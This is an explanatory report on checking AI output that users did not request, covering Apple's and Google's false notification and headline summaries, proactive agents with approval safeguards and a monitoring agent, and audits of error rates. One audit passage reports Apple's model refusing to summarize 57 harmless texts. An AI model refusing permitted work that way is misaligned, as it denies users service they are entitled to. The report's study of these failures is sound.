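# Oversight of AI output that users did not ask for

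## What unprompted AI output is and who can check it

Unprompted AI output, also called ambient output, is content that an AI system generates and shows to a person who did not ask an AI for it. Examples include the one-line summaries that phones put in place of message alerts, the AI-written answers above some search results, and the suggestions that a personal assistant sends without waiting for a request. Requested output is the answer to a question that a person deliberately asked an AI system, as in a chat with ChatGPT. Both kinds contain mistakes, but the reader is doing something different when each kind arrives, and so has a different number of chances to notice them.

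Suppose a finance minister offers to resign and the prime minister rejects the offer. A woman overhears colleagues talking about it and asks a chatbot whether the minister has resigned. The chatbot wrongly says he has. Now suppose she has heard nothing about it when her phone buzzes. An AI summary of a newspaper's alert makes the same false statement, "Finance minister resigns".

In the chat, she framed the question, and she can check the answer against what she half remembers, which is that a colleague used the word "offered". But if she had typed "why did the minister resign?", she would have introduced the mistake herself. With the alert, the newspaper chose the subject and the phone's software generated the wording, and she had no prior expectation to check the text against.

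A user who asks a chatbot a question is waiting for the answer, which probably runs to a paragraph and includes a time and a place that might look odd to her. The alert she didn't ask for is only three words long. Apple tells Mac owners that it summarizes notifications so that they "can scan them for key details", and people who scan as Apple suggests are not reading closely.

Comparing the text with its source is the only step in checking that may be easier for an alert than for a chatbot's answer. Google's *Use AI to manage your notifications* tells Pixel phone owners to expand or tap a summary to see the full thread. A chatbot's answer may not include links, and following them takes longer. But the summary is meant to save readers the effort of opening the thread, and a reader who suspects no error has no reason to open it.

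A follow-up question often exposes a bad answer. If the woman at the stove were using a chatbot, she could ask "who accepted the resignation?", and the reply might show that the story was wrong. She can't question an alert. People who ask a question also usually have some use for the answer, which gives them a natural moment to check it before they act. The woman makes no decision based on her alert, so she never reaches the point at which a careful person would check. She goes on cooking, now believing that the minister resigned, and perhaps mentions it at dinner.

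People who ask a chatbot a question have extra chances to check its answer, but many may accept the answer without using them. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow an automated system's output without adequate checking, and the definition also covers output that the person asked for. Only observing readers can settle whether they check unprompted text less.

### How much the user did

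Products that show unprompted output differ in how much the user did to bring it about. Notification summaries require almost no action. iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone* explains that turning on Apple Intelligence, Apple's package of AI features, also turns on summaries for every installed app allowed to send notifications. Apple later treated news apps with more caution. Andrew Cunningham of Ars Technica, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds*, reported that a test version of iOS 26 had users enable or disable summaries for news and entertainment apps as a separate category.

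Google's summaries, by contrast, were off by default at launch and covered only long English conversations in popular messaging apps, according to 9to5Google's *How AI Notification Summaries work on the Pixel 9 and 10* (2025). Samsung's version ranks alerts as well as summarizing them, so the software also influences which message the owner sees first. Samsung's *Troubleshoot Notification highlights on your Galaxy phone* lists misclassified notifications among the possible faults. On all three makers' phones, the owner never asked about any particular message and may have done nothing more than change a setting months ago.

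Someone who opens a news feed has at least chosen to read. Some feeds replace the publisher's headline with one that a model wrote, and readers can easily mistake it for the publisher's own.

Shoppers see AI review summaries when they visit a product page with a purchase in mind. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's version, which the company began testing in the summer of 2023. It opens with the words "Customers say" and ends with a note that the text comes from customer reviews. Shoppers can compare the summary with the reviews, which are also available to them. In a randomized experiment with 278 people, participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the AI summary, yet often underestimated how much the summary had influenced their judgment. This is a problem for any safeguard that depends on the reader, because people have little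 reason to check a text that they think did not influence them.

Writing suggestions are words that an email program or document editor offers ahead of the cursor as the user writes. They enter the text only if the user accepts them, and the user knows better than anyone what the sentence was supposed to mean.

AI Overviews, the answers that Google writes and places on some search results pages, are only partly unprompted. The user has a question in mind, as in a chat, but did not choose to have an AI answer it. They typed it into a search engine, which for decades returned a list of sources to choose from. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) draw this contrast with chatbots in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* and add that many readers may not realize a machine wrote the answer. Google reports that the feature has more than 2 billion users.

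Users also cannot easily predict when an overview will appear. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending queries through Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Queries phrased as questions produced an overview 64.7% of the time, and other queries 9.5%. Two people who want to know the same thing can therefore get different results, one with an overview and one without, because one typed a full question and the other typed keywords. An overview allows the first step of the comparison, as a chat does, and links to the pages it cites, but nobody asked for it, as with the alert.

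### Assistants that act

Proactive agents are at the far end of the range, and they complicate it. Their users do the most in advance, since they install or subscribe, connect accounts and describe their goals, but they may have done nothing when a suggestion arrives. OpenAI had already moved ChatGPT in this direction with Pulse. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Knows What You Need Before You Ask* described Pulse as a feature that delivers personalized updates before the user asks. The products of late 2026 go further, because they can carry out the next step as well as write about it.

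Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the United States on 8 September 2026 for people aged 18 and over. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) explains that a chatbot helps draft an email reply, while an agent could in theory read a coworker's message, work out a response and send it. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) states that the agent makes suggestions unprompted and uses details a person mentioned only once, for instance by taking friends' dietary restrictions into account before sending dinner invitations.

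OpenAI's Dots followed on 29 September. On 2 December the company extended them from its $100-a-month plan to the $20 one, and to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. A Dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on the access the user grants. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, looks up the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

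Both companies place the user's check at the last step, when the agent acts. Meta says that Muse asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and that it keeps a full record of what it has done and plans to do. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent that never clocks out* (Keverenge, 2026) lists similar limits for Dots. Background research that nobody requested uses read-only tools, users can write rules that require approval or block an action, and jobs such as changing a password always stay with the user. A new Dot also starts without access to the user's other tools and requests it as tasks require. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI’s Dots*, found these requests natural rather than annoying after a few days of use.

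An approval prompt is a real safeguard that notification summaries lack, but it works better against unwanted actions than against false premises. The owner of the television can easily refuse a refund request. But the agent asks for approval in the same unrequested message in which it tells the owner that the cheaper set is the same model and that the shop's policy still covers a purchase from three weeks ago. To check those facts, the owner must go back to the shop's website, which the agent was meant to make unnecessary. Read-only research has a similar gap. It cannot spend money or send anything, but it still produces text that somebody reads and may believe.

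"Ambient scribes", which record medical consultations and draft the clinical notes, fall outside this topic because clinicians request their output. "Ambient" refers to the microphone, which listens in the background. The clinician switches the scribe on, expects a note, and reviews it before it goes into the patient's record. The clinician can also compare the draft with their memory of the consultation, whereas few readers of a news alert were present at the event. Clinicians in a hurry may still sign notes they have barely read, but checking is part of their job, so findings about scribes do not carry over to someone glancing at a phone.

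### How often errors get through

How many mistakes readers come to believe depends partly on two rates. The trigger rate is how often a system shows its output. For AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues measured 13.7% across all their queries. The error rate is the share of shown outputs that are wrong by a stated test. Xu and colleagues broke the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages that the overview cited. They found 11.0% of the claims unsupported, 4.1% because they conflicted with the cited page and about 7% because the retrieved text did not address them. This test does not establish whether a claim is true, since a claim that the cited page does not address may well be true, and a claim that repeats a mistake from the page passes. The 11.0% is also a share of claims, so it does not give the share of overviews that contain a mistake.

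The catch rate is the share of errors that readers notice before the errors affect what they believe or do. Measuring it requires observing readers, not just auditing the texts.

An invented example shows how the three combine. A group of phones receives 1,000 long messages and summarizes 400 of them, a trigger rate of 40%. If 5% of the summaries are wrong, there are 20 errors. If readers catch a quarter of those, 15 get through. If readers catch half, 10 get through. The maker can also reduce the number to 10 by lowering the error rate to about 3.3%, even if readers still catch only a quarter.

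Abstention can also reduce the number of errors that get through. A system abstains when it shows nothing, or the original text, because it is not confident enough. Suppose the phones drop the 100 summaries most likely to be wrong, and those contain half of the errors. Then 300 summaries remain with 10 errors, and seven or eight get through. However, it is hard to identify which summaries are most likely to be wrong.

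Existing products mostly use simple rules to determine when to withhold output. Google's Pixel phones do not summarize brief texts, messages in several languages or strings of emoji, according to 9to5Google. Android Authority had earlier found limits of 25 to 200 words per message and 50 summaries a day, though it could not tell whether they still applied at launch. Such rules only roughly approximate how confident a system is in its output. Google says it shows AI Overviews where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses" and holds them back on sensitive or fast-changing topics. Xu and colleagues did find markedly lower trigger rates for politically sensitive topics, but Google does not publish its criteria. A person loses less when a phone withholds a summary than when a chatbot declines to answer, because the phone still shows the original message.

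### Oversight that does not depend on the reader

If readers catch few errors, other people have to catch them, and they can do so at several stages, starting with testing before release. OpenAI tracks its agents' performance with an evaluation called LifeVal. The tasks Forlini mentions are booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists, which are jobs a person might hand over. A good score on them is weak evidence that an agent was right to interrupt somebody with a suggestion, or that the suggestion was true. OpenAI also worked with subscribers to its more expensive plan to refine Dots before offering them more widely, which was in effect another test, on willing users.

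In *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) calls it irresponsible to have a language model summarize headlines without human review. A news organization could review the summaries of its own alerts. Nobody could do this for private messages, because there are too many and the reviewer would have to read them.

Monitoring after release faces the same obstacle. As Willison understands it, a model on the device itself writes Apple's notification summaries. That protects privacy, but a bad summary may leave no trace except on one person's screen. Muse has a built-in monitor, a separate agent called the Sentinel, and Meta says that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without the Sentinel's approval. This check, as Meta describes it, covers what leaves the machine, so it would not cover a mistaken suggestion to Muse's own user.

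Outside auditors can find faults that no individual reader could. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested Apple's summarizing model on 200 generated news stories. The summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity in 53% of cases when the character was White, 64% when Black, and more than 80% when Hispanic or Asian. Each summary might be accurate on its own, so the pattern is visible only across many of them. The auditors could run this test because Apple lets outside developers use the model, as The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* explains. Because the news stories were generated, the percentages may not match those for real notifications. AI Overviews are easier to audit as people see them, because anyone can run a search and save the page, though Xu and colleagues searched from only one location in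 the United States.

Mistakes in unprompted output are harder to correct than mistakes in a chat, where the user can return to the conversation. By the time anyone spots a false summary, its readers have swiped it away, and a publisher whose headline the software garbled cannot reach them. The remaining option is to withdraw the feature. In January 2025, Apple planned to disable its summaries of news notifications after false alerts that appeared to come from the BBC and The New York Times, Willison noted in an update. The summaries returned in the test version of iOS 26 with a warning that summarizing may change a headline's meaning.

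## Reported failures in notifications and news feeds

Apple released summaries of news alerts as part of Apple Intelligence in October 2024 and withdrew them in January 2025. The best-known false summaries date from those three months. Google began rewriting headlines in its news feed about a year later and continued despite similar complaints.

### From an arrest warrant to an arrest

On 21 November 2024 an iPhone combined three New York Times alerts into one line: "Netanyahu arrested; Jussie Smollett's conviction overturned; Matt Gaetz withdraws from consideration". Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, had not been arrested. The newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for him. Ken Schwencke, an editor at the investigative news site ProPublica, posted a screenshot on the social network Bluesky. Pearl (2026), in *Apple to Reportedly Take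 Another Stab at Mixing AI and News*, treats that post as the first public sign of the problem. Graham Fraser (2024) reported for BBC News that the BBC could not independently verify the screenshot and that the New York Times declined to comment.

The on-device model behind the line is small. Willison understood it to have about three billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It reduces a long alert, or a stack of several, to a few words per item, separated by semicolons. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* explains that the difficulty is how little text the model has to work with. A news alert is already an editor's summary of an article, and the model shortens it again without access to the details the editor left out.

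A model summarized an alert about a court's arrest warrant for Netanyahu as "Netanyahu arrested". By dropping "warrant" and changing "arrest" to "arrested", it reported a completed arrest when the court had only authorized one that might never happen. The summary still read like an ordinary headline. Pixel Envy gives a subtler example of the same kind, in which a summary said that a "vaccine lawyer" was helping to pick health officials, when the story was about an anti-vaccine lawyer.

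The feature became notorious after an error in mid-December, within days of Apple Intelligence's UK launch. A summary of BBC News alerts began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the suspect in the killing of the American insurance executive Brian Thompson, was alive and in prison in Pennsylvania. The other two items in the summary, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate. Heise online's *Threat to journalism* noted that the text of the BBC's original alert remained unclear, so nobody can trace this error word by word, as was possible with the warrant error.

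Both lines appeared under the publisher's name, with only a small icon to show Apple's part in them, so readers who trusted the BBC had good reason to believe a sentence it had not written. A newsroom controls the text it sends, but the phone rewrites that text after it arrives, and the newsroom learns what its audience saw only when somebody sends it a screenshot. The BBC complained to Apple and stressed that audiences must be able to trust anything "published in our name". Apple declined to comment.

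The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders then urged Apple to disable the feature. Vincent Berthier, the head of its technology desk, argued that "facts can't be decided by a roll of the dice", as quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries*. In a written statement, the organization went further, arguing that generative AI services in general were too immature to inform the public and "should not be allowed on the market for such uses". 9to5Mac found this so vague that it could mean a ban on anything from Apple's summaries to all generative AI.

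### More errors, then a withdrawal

More false alerts followed over the New Year. One said that Luke Littler had won the PDC World Darts Championship hours before the final, according to Silicon UK's *Apple Suspends AI-Generated News Notifications After Errors*. Another said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal was Brazilian and had come out as gay. Nadal is Spanish, so the error suggests that the model had attached his name to a story about somebody else. That would be a different kind of mistake from the one about the warrant, because dropping a word cannot introduce a new name.

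Apple first responded to the BBC in January, about a month after the complaint, and offered a software update that would label AI-written summaries more clearly. Silicon UK reports that the company was not planning to suspend the feature at that point. The offer drew more criticism, including from Britain's National Union of Journalists, which called on Apple to remove the summaries altogether. The label would have told readers that AI wrote the false summary, but they would still have received it.

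In the middle of the month Geoffrey Fowler, the Washington Post's technology columnist, posted a summary that Apple's AI had made of his newspaper's alerts. It wrongly reported that Pete Hegseth, Donald Trump's choice for defense secretary, had been fired and that the Senate had confirmed Pam Bondi and Marco Rubio, on whom it had not yet voted. The next day another summary reported that the Senate had confirmed Rubio's successor as senator, although the governor of Florida fills that seat. The day after that, Apple suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps, beginning with the test version of iOS 18.3.

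BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* called the suspension a rare U-turn by a company that seldom responds to criticism. Apple described the summaries as "temporarily unavailable" and promised improvements. Reporters Without Borders wanted Apple to keep them off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline, a condition that no summarizer or human headline writer could literally meet. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, told the BBC that companies had no systematic way, apart from human oversight, to guarantee that a model would never make things up.

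Summaries of other apps' alerts continued but now appeared in italics. Silicon Republic reported that users could also turn off summaries for a single app from the lock screen.

### What Apple changed for the return

Apple brought back news summaries in July 2025 in the fourth beta of iOS 26, and released them to the public with the final version that September. AppleInsider noted that only one of the three app categories on the set-up screen, news and entertainment, had a warning. The warning, in red text, read: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* mentions an option to report concerns about a summary, which Apple had also offered in 2024.

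The warning appears at set-up, and iDrop News' *AI News Summaries Return in iOS 26 Beta 4* found no other explicit warning after that screen. An owner might therefore see it in September and receive a false alert in March. The alert itself is labeled with italic type and the words "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", according to Tom's Guide's *Apple Intelligence will summarize news again in iOS 26*. This label is more informative than the 2024 icon because it identifies the summary's source in words. But it does not include a warning that the meaning may have changed, and experiments are needed to determine whether people act on such labels.

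Apple said it had also improved the quality of the summaries, but testers soon found odd ones. Five alerts from Apple's own News app became "Cannabis smells everywhere; Ozzy Osbourne's influence on heavy metal; smell and age intelligence". heise online judged that every point was true but that the whole made little sense. Such nonsense is less harmful than a false report of an arrest, because readers who see it at least know to open the original. The underlying problem remained that the model worked from a short alert without the article behind it. heise online thought that giving the model access to the article would be technically hard to reconcile with Apple's privacy promises. The BBC had asked Apple not to bring the summaries back.

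Apple still offers notification summaries in late 2026. According to its *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27, owners turn them on in the settings and select which notifications to include, and they can change the choice for each app later. The instructions omit the warning about headlines.

In 2026, Apple introduced a new generation of models, including a successor to its three-billion-parameter model for phones. Apple's graders preferred the new model's answers on 45.6% of general text prompts and the old model's on 23.3%. This is an improvement, but the prompts were not stacks of news alerts, and Apple's published results for particular features cover synthetic voices and dictation. A model that writes better answers in general can still drop the word "warrant" when it has only two or three words to use.

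Apple's newest deals with publishers cover output that users request. The deals, announced on 30 November 2026, bring reporting from the Associated Press, the BBC, CNN, the Guardian, the Washington Post and others into the answers of Siri AI, Apple's voice assistant. The partners include two publishers whose alerts Apple's software had garbled. iMore's *Siri AI’s news partnerships include AP and BBC* (2026) says that the answers link to their sources, and that Apple gave no comparative figures for accuracy. Somebody who asks Siri about the news can therefore get an answer that draws on full reports and links to them. The unrequested summaries that reviewers have described on the same phone did neither.

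### Feeds, search results and reviews

Google's case concerns Discover, the personalized news feed on Android phones. In early December 2025, reporters at The Verge noticed that some headlines in Discover were not the ones newsrooms had written. Ars Technica's headline for a story about the Steam Machine, a games computer from Valve, included the words "don't expect it to be priced like one", meaning like a console. Discover showed "Steam Machine price revealed" instead. The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed* quotes both versions and gives a second example, in which the headline of a report that one AMD graphics card was outselling a whole series of Nvidia cards at one German retailer became "AMD GPU tops Nvidia".

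In the second example, as with the arrest warrant, shortening removed the limits of a claim. The headline omitted the retailer and the country, so a sales figure from one shop became a general claim. The Steam Machine headline is worse because there was no price to reveal. 9to5Google found that Discover had also misrepresented one of its own stories. It had advised readers that a faster type of wireless charger made little difference, but Discover's version was "Qi2 slows older Pixels", which is false.

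Publishers had a particular grievance because Google's own rules for Discover are against clickbait. PC Gamer pointed out that Google may rank a site lower if it promises a revelation that its article does not contain. PC Gamer's writer asked readers not to blame the site for headlines such as "BG3 players exploit children", which is about a video game.

Android Authority (2025) reported that Google at first called the rewriting a "small UI [user interface] experiment" and said it was meant to help people grasp articles more quickly. In January 2026, Google told The Verge that the headlines were now a feature that "performs well for user satisfaction". The statement included no figure or method, and it does not address the complaint, because satisfaction can be high even when headlines are wrong. Someone who reads that a price has been announced and scrolls on has no reason to be dissatisfied,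 since only people who open the article find that it contains no price.

Google also argues that it does not replace anyone's headline, because the AI-written titles belong to "trending topics", groups of stories from several outlets that need a title of their own. This argument has some merit, since the cards do differ from ordinary ones. Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) describes a trending-topic card as showing up to three outlets' icons and a line such as "Android Authority +11", with no Follow button. Tapping the title opens an AI summary, and tapping the line of outlets opens a list of the stories with their original headlines. But the picture comes from the first outlet named, and tapping it opens that outlet's article, so a reader would have to know that the missing Follow button means the outlet did not write the title.

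The explicit disclosure, "Generated with AI, which can make mistakes", is behind a "See more" button in the summary, so people who only scan the feed don't see it. *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) reports that the cards often link to just one story rather than several. In its example, the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" promoted a PCMag article that reported the opposite.

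In March 2026 The Verge found a similar test in Google Search. Its headline "Microsoft is rebranding Copilot in the most Microsoft way possible" had become "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". Google told CJR that automated systems had generated titles in Search for many years, that this small experiment aimed to match titles to queries, and that the model had worked from text on the article's page. It had no plans to roll the feature out but would run similar tests. The complaint here was mainly about control. The new title is clumsy but does not reverse the story as the drone headline did, and the people who saw it had typed a query. An incident database run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, still lists the Search test as a case of realized harm, under the title *Google's AI-Generated Headlines in Search Results Spark Misinformation Concerns*. That entry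 is itself marked as AI-generated, so it adds little to the reporting it summarizes.

AI summaries of reviews can mislead even when they don't carry a publisher's name. In July 2026, *AI wants to summarize it all* (Agarwal, 2026) reported that AI summaries on the travel site TripAdvisor called unsafe hotels "spotless" and "friendly". Most guests may well have agreed. A summary of what guests usually mention can accurately reflect the typical review and still omit the few reviews that describe a danger, which are the ones travelers most need.

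### Who found the errors

| Text | Who made it public | Who objected | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Netanyahu arrested", November 2024 | An editor at ProPublica | The same editor; the New York Times declined to comment | Apple suspended news summaries about eight weeks later |
| "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", December 2024 | The BBC | The BBC, Reporters Without Borders, the National Union of Journalists | Apple replied in January and suspended the feature after about five weeks |
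| False firing of Pete Hegseth, January 2025 | A Washington Post columnist | The same columnist | Apple suspended the feature two days later |
| "Steam Machine price revealed", December 2025 | The Verge | Technology news sites | Google made the rewriting permanent about seven weeks later |
| Retitled Copilot story in Search, March 2026 | The Verge | The Verge and search specialists | Google said within about a month that it had no plans to roll the feature out |

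The first three rows all end in the same suspension, so the drop from eight weeks to two days does not show that Apple became faster. The wait was shortest after the Washington Post error because that error came last. The short wait also does not show that a columnist's post worked better than the BBC's formal complaint, which had been building pressure for a month. Google faced objections from several publishers over Discover but did not withdraw the feature. One difference may be that Apple's errors involved an arrest, a suicide attempt and a man's sexuality, while many of Google's concerned gadgets.

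Journalists brought all these errors to public attention, and they are unusual readers. Schwencke follows the news for a living, Fowler works for the newspaper whose alerts he was reading, and both had an audience for their screenshots. A person whose phone garbles a text from a school has no such audience, and the school won't learn of the error. Owners could report a bad summary to Apple from the phone, but when Fraser wrote, Apple had not disclosed how many reports it had received. The auditors at AI Forensics did not rely on chance sightings, because they ran Apple's model on stories of their own.

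A few screenshots cannot establish an error rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many summaries were correct. Nor is it known how many people saw each error. The Mangione alert went to "an unknown number of people", according to TheWrap's *Apple AI-Generated News Alert Claims Luigi Mangione Shot Himself*. Suppose that phones show ten million news summaries a day. An error rate of one in a hundred would produce 100,000 false alerts daily, and a rate of one in 100,000 would produce 100. Either rate could easily have supplied the few examples that journalists published in two months.

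The examples are not typical errors either, because a summary that invents a murder suspect's suicide attempt is more newsworthy than one that gets a meeting time wrong. Some errors are also harmless and easy to catch. One commenter under the MacRumors article kept the summaries on because they made a partner's messages funny, as in "Lorna late for work, ate chickens instead", which anyone who knows Lorna would recognise as a mistake. The "vaccine lawyer" summary is harder to catch because it is plausible, and Pixel Envy's author noticed it while scrolling through notifications with the BBC's complaint already in mind.

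## Audits of how often deployed summaries are wrong

Measuring an error rate requires choosing a set of inputs in advance, running all of them through the system and checking every output, including the many correct ones that nobody would post online. In 2026 several outside groups did this for Apple's on-device model and Google's AI Overviews. Their headline error rates range from 9% to more than 40%, largely because they used different inputs and counted different things as errors.

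### Apple's model

To test for stereotyping, AI Forensics wrote texts that left out a detail a stereotype could fill in. One example, which The Decoder reproduces, mentions two clients, one of them gay, and does not specify which of them tested positive. The summary from Apple's model said it was the gay client. Across 900 such scenarios, AI Forensics found that the model invented a link 15% of the time, and that 72% of the invented links followed a stereotype. Google's Gemma3-1B, which has about a third as many parameters, invented a link in 6% of cases. The comparison is more reliable than either percentage because both models summarized the same texts. It suggests that Apple's model does not make these errors simply because it is small enough to run on a phone.

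The 15% comes from 900 texts that each contained a trap. Most real messages have none, so the figure doesn't measure how many of an iPhone owner's summaries contain an invention. If one message in 100 mentioned two people and left open which of them did something, the same model would produce 1.5 such inventions per 1,000 summaries. Nobody knows how common such messages are, and AI Forensics described its scenarios, in a passage that AppleInsider quotes, as "not naturalistic notifications". The 15% is not an upper limit either, because the test counted only one kind of mistake. It would not have counted a summary that turned an arrest warrant into an arrest.

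The error rate also changed a great deal when the auditors changed the test. In more than 70,000 scenarios with two professionals and a pronoun that could refer to either, the model picked one of them 77% of the time, perhaps because it is hard to write a short sentence about "she" without deciding who she is. That was five times the rate at which the same model made much the same error in the other test. Two thirds of the choices followed gender stereotypes.

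*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested Apple's model on more everyday material, a mixture of 310 emails, news articles and technical texts. Another AI model judged that the source supported 86.2% of the summaries, so about one in seven contained something unsupported. Three other small models scored between 68% and 81%. The 86.2% is a loose estimate, because no person checked the judgments and a second AI judge disagreed with the first 12% of the time, about as often as the first judge found a summary unsupported.

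Apple's model also refused to summarize 57 of the 310 texts (18.4%), although all were harmless. The other models refused none. These refusals count as abstention, but they are not evidence that the model withholds the summaries most likely to be wrong.

In a separate test of whether users could recognize the model's mistakes, Pandey and colleagues tried to predict which of its answers were wrong from 15 features that users can see, such as length, readability and hedging words. They used 3,019 short answers that the model had given with high stated confidence, most of them wrong. The predictions scored 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These were answers to questions, so the result may not hold for summaries, but "Netanyahu arrested" also looked like a true headline.

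Both audits tested the general-purpose model that Apple gives developers. For its own features, Apple adds adapters, which are extra sets of trained weights that specialize the model for one task, such as summarizing. Apple does not let outsiders use these adapters, and Pandey and colleagues accept that the private version may perform as well as Apple reports. The 15% and the 86.2% therefore describe what a third-party app would get from the model, and Apple's own notification summaries on the lock screen may be better or worse.

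### Google's answers to questions with known answers

The most widely reported audit of AI Overviews began when The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI startup, to check their accuracy. Webb (2026) explains the method in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 short factual questions that OpenAI had compiled with their answers. Oumi's software typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of any overview, extracted the text and collected the passages the overview linked to. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared the overview with the answer key, and Oumi's own checking model, HallOumi++, compared each of the overview's claims with the linked passages.

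Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model wrote the most complex answers, and again in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. The accuracy of Google's AI Overviews rose from 85% to 91%. Some of the remaining errors came from misreading a good source. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* describes an overview that said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, even though it linked to the Hall's own site, which lists him as a member. Other errors came from poor sources. One overview gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, it had drawn on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information.

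The evidence comes from only some of the 4,326 searches. Webb explains that Oumi kept only overviews for which the software could find a passage at every link, which left 1,609 in February. Of those, 91% were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their links.

Webb's chart shows that the share of all overviews that were correct but not fully supported rose from 37% to 56% between the two rounds, based on only the 158 questions with usable results in both. Press reports described these figures as shares of the correct answers alone, but those shares are about 42% and 60%. The rise is too large to attribute to chance even with 158 questions, so the finding that Google's answers became both more accurate and harder to verify still holds.

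The support test was also stricter than the accuracy test. An overview failed the support test if any claim in it lacked backing, but passed the accuracy test if it answered the question, whatever else it contained. Search Engine Land mentions an overview that gave the correct age at which the baseball player Dick Drago died but the wrong date of death.

Google rejected the study. A spokesperson told The Deep View that the study "uses one AI to grade another on an old benchmark" known for errors, and that its questions don't reflect what people search for (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026).

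The complaint about AI graders is stronger against the support figures than against the 91%, because deciding whether a passage supports a sentence takes more judgment than comparing a short answer with an answer key. Oumi checked its graders by hand, but Webb's example of such a check covers only 25 overviews. Later evidence suggests that the public version of Oumi's checker is too strict. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) compared it with human coders on 100 statements. The coders found 67 of them supported, and the checker found 54. HallOumi++ is an improved version, so it may have less of this problem.

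For the answer key, Google prefers a fact-checked set that it built from about a quarter of the SimpleQA questions. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about three percentage points of each other. This suggests that the choice of set doesn't change the general picture, but three points would be a third of a 9% error rate.

The objection about unrepresentative questions is harder to answer. OpenAI kept a question in SimpleQA only if at least one AI model had failed it in a preliminary test, according to The Decoder, so the set is harder than a random sample of simple questions would be. But ordinary searches can be difficult in other ways. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) describes how Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, saw a headline about the wrestler Hulk Hogan's widow and asked Google when Hogan had died. He got an overview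 stating that there were "no credible reports" of the death, directly above a newspaper article about it. Punwasi already expected Hogan to be dead and had a source contradicting the overview on the same screen, but few readers of a phone alert would have both.

The Decoder also notes that Oumi did not test how often people would have found the right answer from the ordinary links alone. Without that comparison, a 9% error rate cannot show whether overviews leave searchers better or worse informed.

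### Wrong claims and unsupported claims

Xu and colleagues took their trending searches from Google's public list, in 19 categories from sports to health. These searches have no reference answers, so the researchers compared each overview with the pages it cited.

They did this in two steps, both with the AI model Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning. In the first, the model split each overview into claims that each state one fact. It broke up compound sentences, replaced pronouns with names so that each claim made sense alone, and dropped headings and repetitions. A typical overview produced 12 claims. In the second, the model compared each claim with the full text of all the pages the overview cited and gave the claim one of five labels.

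| Label | Share of claims | Example of a claim and what the cited pages contain |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners*. A page reports this directly. |
| Vague | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. A page gives that time, but for 2025. |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film. One page gives 2024 and another 2023. |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. The pages describe a loop around it without entering orbit. |
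| Omitted | 7.0% | Coachella festival tickets are available on AXS. No page mentions AXS. |

The last three labels make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. The 4.1% that conflict with a cited page include both "Ambiguous" and "Incorrect" claims, and only 2.7% of claims flatly contradict a source. In the *Good Grief* example, one of the two pages agrees with the overview, and the overview may well be right.

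Coachella may likewise sell tickets through AXS even though none of the cited pages mention it. Some claims were also marked unsupported for reasons unrelated to the overview. The researchers did not read pages on social media and video sites, and 60% of the "Incorrect" and "Omitted" claims came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Only 48% of claims in the climate category had support, mainly because people had searched for weather forecasts and the overviews gave live figures that had changed by the time the researchers saved the cited pages.

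Two people checked the pipeline by hand. They agreed with 98 of 100 sampled labels and found only 24 badly formed claims among 1,379. But the splitting step missed 273 facts in 100 overviews, so about a sixth of what the overviews stated never reached the checking step.

The results look worse when counted by overview instead of by claim. At least one claim was unsupported in 58.1% of the overviews, though fewer than 3% lacked support for more than half of their claims. Readers are therefore much more likely to see an overview with some unsupported claims than one that is mostly unsupported.

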